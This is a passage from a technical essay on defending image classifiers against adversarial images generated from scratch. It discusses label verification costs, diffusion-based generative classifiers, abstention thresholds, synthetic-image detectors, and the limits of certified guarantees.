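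Wrong labels might explain why Song and colleagues' images were less useful for training. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on them, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.3 percentage points on MNIST, 1.4 on house numbers and 1.1 on faces. In the two groups' human checks, people had rejected the intended label much more often for Song and colleagues' images than for Poursaeed and colleagues' LSUN images. Poursaeed and colleagues instead point out that their own images look more like real photographs. Training only on images whose labels people had confirmed would help separate the two explanations.

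Checking the labels is affordable for a small dataset. At the speed and pay assumed earlier, three judgements on each of 10,000 images would cost about £525. Researchers still need this check if they use a low guidance scale and keep only the images that fool the classifier, because people rejected 30% of the images that Kollovieh and colleagues produced this way.

### Classifiers built from generative models

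An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, and chooses the class y for which p(x | y) · p(y) is largest. With a diffusion model, one can add noise to the image, have the model predict that noise once for each class label, and choose the label with the smallest average error,

‖η − η̂(xₖ, y)‖².

If the label "burger" helps the model predict the noise better than "banana" does, the classifier outputs "burger".

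Using a diffusion model as the classifier should help against some from-scratch attacks. A diffusion model prompted for a burger tends to produce images that are probable for that label, so a classifier built from the same model will tend to label them as burgers. To change the label to banana, the attacker has to make the image more probable as a banana, which may mean drawing a real one. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also describes diffusion classifiers as resistant to misleading correlations and prone to errors similar to people's. If both hold for generated images, attacks based on shortcuts, such as NatADiff, should transfer less well to diffusion classifiers.

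The classifier would also share the generator's mistakes. If the generator draws the wrong kind of crane, the classifier may still output the requested class, and an automatic test would record no error. An attacker could also use a different generator, whose images might expose errors that the first generator's images never do.

Older generative classifiers had a serious accuracy problem. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that some generative classifiers were robust on MNIST, but those built from variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model, classified fewer than half of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. An attacker needs no special method against such a classifier, because it will probably misclassify any ordinary photograph. Newer diffusion classifiers need a separate noise prediction for every class they consider, which takes a lot of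 computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier that is allowed to abstain, as in the contest Brown and colleagues proposed, can avoid an error even when it can't identify the correct class. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold. This should catch images near the decision boundary, but an attacker can search for images that it misclassifies with high confidence.

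In the one-dimensional example, a threshold of 95% makes the victim abstain on pictures between 0.76 and 2.24. Without guidance, this cuts valid errors by nine tenths, from 6% of the pictures to 0.6%. With AdvDiff's guidance at a scale of 10, it cuts them by only about six tenths, from 67% to 27%. Abstention also rejects 21% of the unguided pictures.

The threshold makes the attacker's task harder because a valid, confident error must now lie between 2.24 and 2.5, and stronger guidance can easily overshoot that range and produce a label flip. The attacker can still generate many pictures and select the few that fall within the range, provided that someone checks what the pictures show.

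A classifier could also abstain on images to which a generative model assigns low probability. This would reject static and many damaged pictures, but it has the same weakness as purification, because a diffusion model can produce adversarial images that look natural.

### Detecting synthetic images

A detector tries to tell whether a generative model made an image, whatever the image shows. If the system accepts only photographs, it can reject every synthetic image without deciding whether the requested label is correct, so label flips and valid errors are equally easy to reject.

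Rejecting generated images works only where real photographs are expected. A website that allows digital art can't reject every generated image, although it could send some of them to human moderators. A detector also wouldn't catch a manufactured copy of the misleading stop sign in Song and colleagues' example, because the car's camera would take a real photograph of it.

Even a good detector can flag more real images than attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose a website receives a million real photographs and 1,000 generated attacks, and its detector flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the real photographs. It would flag 950 attacks and 10,000 real photographs, so moderators would have to review 10,950 images to find the 950 attacks.

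Detectors may also fail on new generators. A detector trained on images from known models can learn traces peculiar to those models, which a different model may not leave. Training the detector on more generators would help with those generators, but a new one may still leave different traces. An attacker with access to the detector can also treat it as a second victim classifier and add its gradient to the guidance.

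### What would a guarantee have to assume?

None of the defences described here guarantees correct answers on images made from scratch. Randomised smoothing has a proof, but it covers only small changes to a given image. Poursaeed and colleagues tested a smoothed ResNet-50 on their StyleGAN images of cats and cars. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on images with altered noise variables and 21.7% on those with altered style variables. They say this breaks the certified defence, although the proof never covered these images. They also say it is unclear how to define a provable defence against unrestricted attacks.

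Under a full guarantee, the classifier would output either the human label o(x) or "abstain" for every image x in a set S of legitimate images. To prove this, the defender needs an exact description of S and of the correct label for each image in it. If S contains every image people can label, that description would already amount to a perfect classifier.

The defender could instead define S as the images that one generator G can make from a bounded range of latent vectors z, and assume that each image shows its requested class y. The defender would then have to prove that f(G(z, y)) = y for every such z and y. But real generators, including Imagen, sometimes produce an image of the wrong class, and the guarantee would require the classifier to mislabel those images.

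Such a proof would also be hard to carry out. Suppose the latent vectors have 128 entries and fill a ball, and the defender can certify smaller balls a tenth as wide. Covering the whole ball would take at least 10¹²⁸ smaller ones for each class. A method that certifies larger regions might avoid needing so many, but the proof would still not cover images from another generator.

A statistical guarantee is easier to obtain. If a classifier correctly labels all 3,000 images drawn at random from a fixed source, its error rate on that source is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This assumes that future images are also drawn at random from that source, whereas an attacker searches for images the classifier gets wrong.

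A defender can also get a guarantee by abstaining on almost every image. The classifier could answer only when an image lies within a small distance of a labelled photograph. If no change of that size alters the human label, every answer is correct. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail at the larger distances used for MNIST, so the distance would have to be very small. Nearly every new photograph would then be too far from the labelled ones, and the classifier would reject ordinary users' images along with the attacker's.
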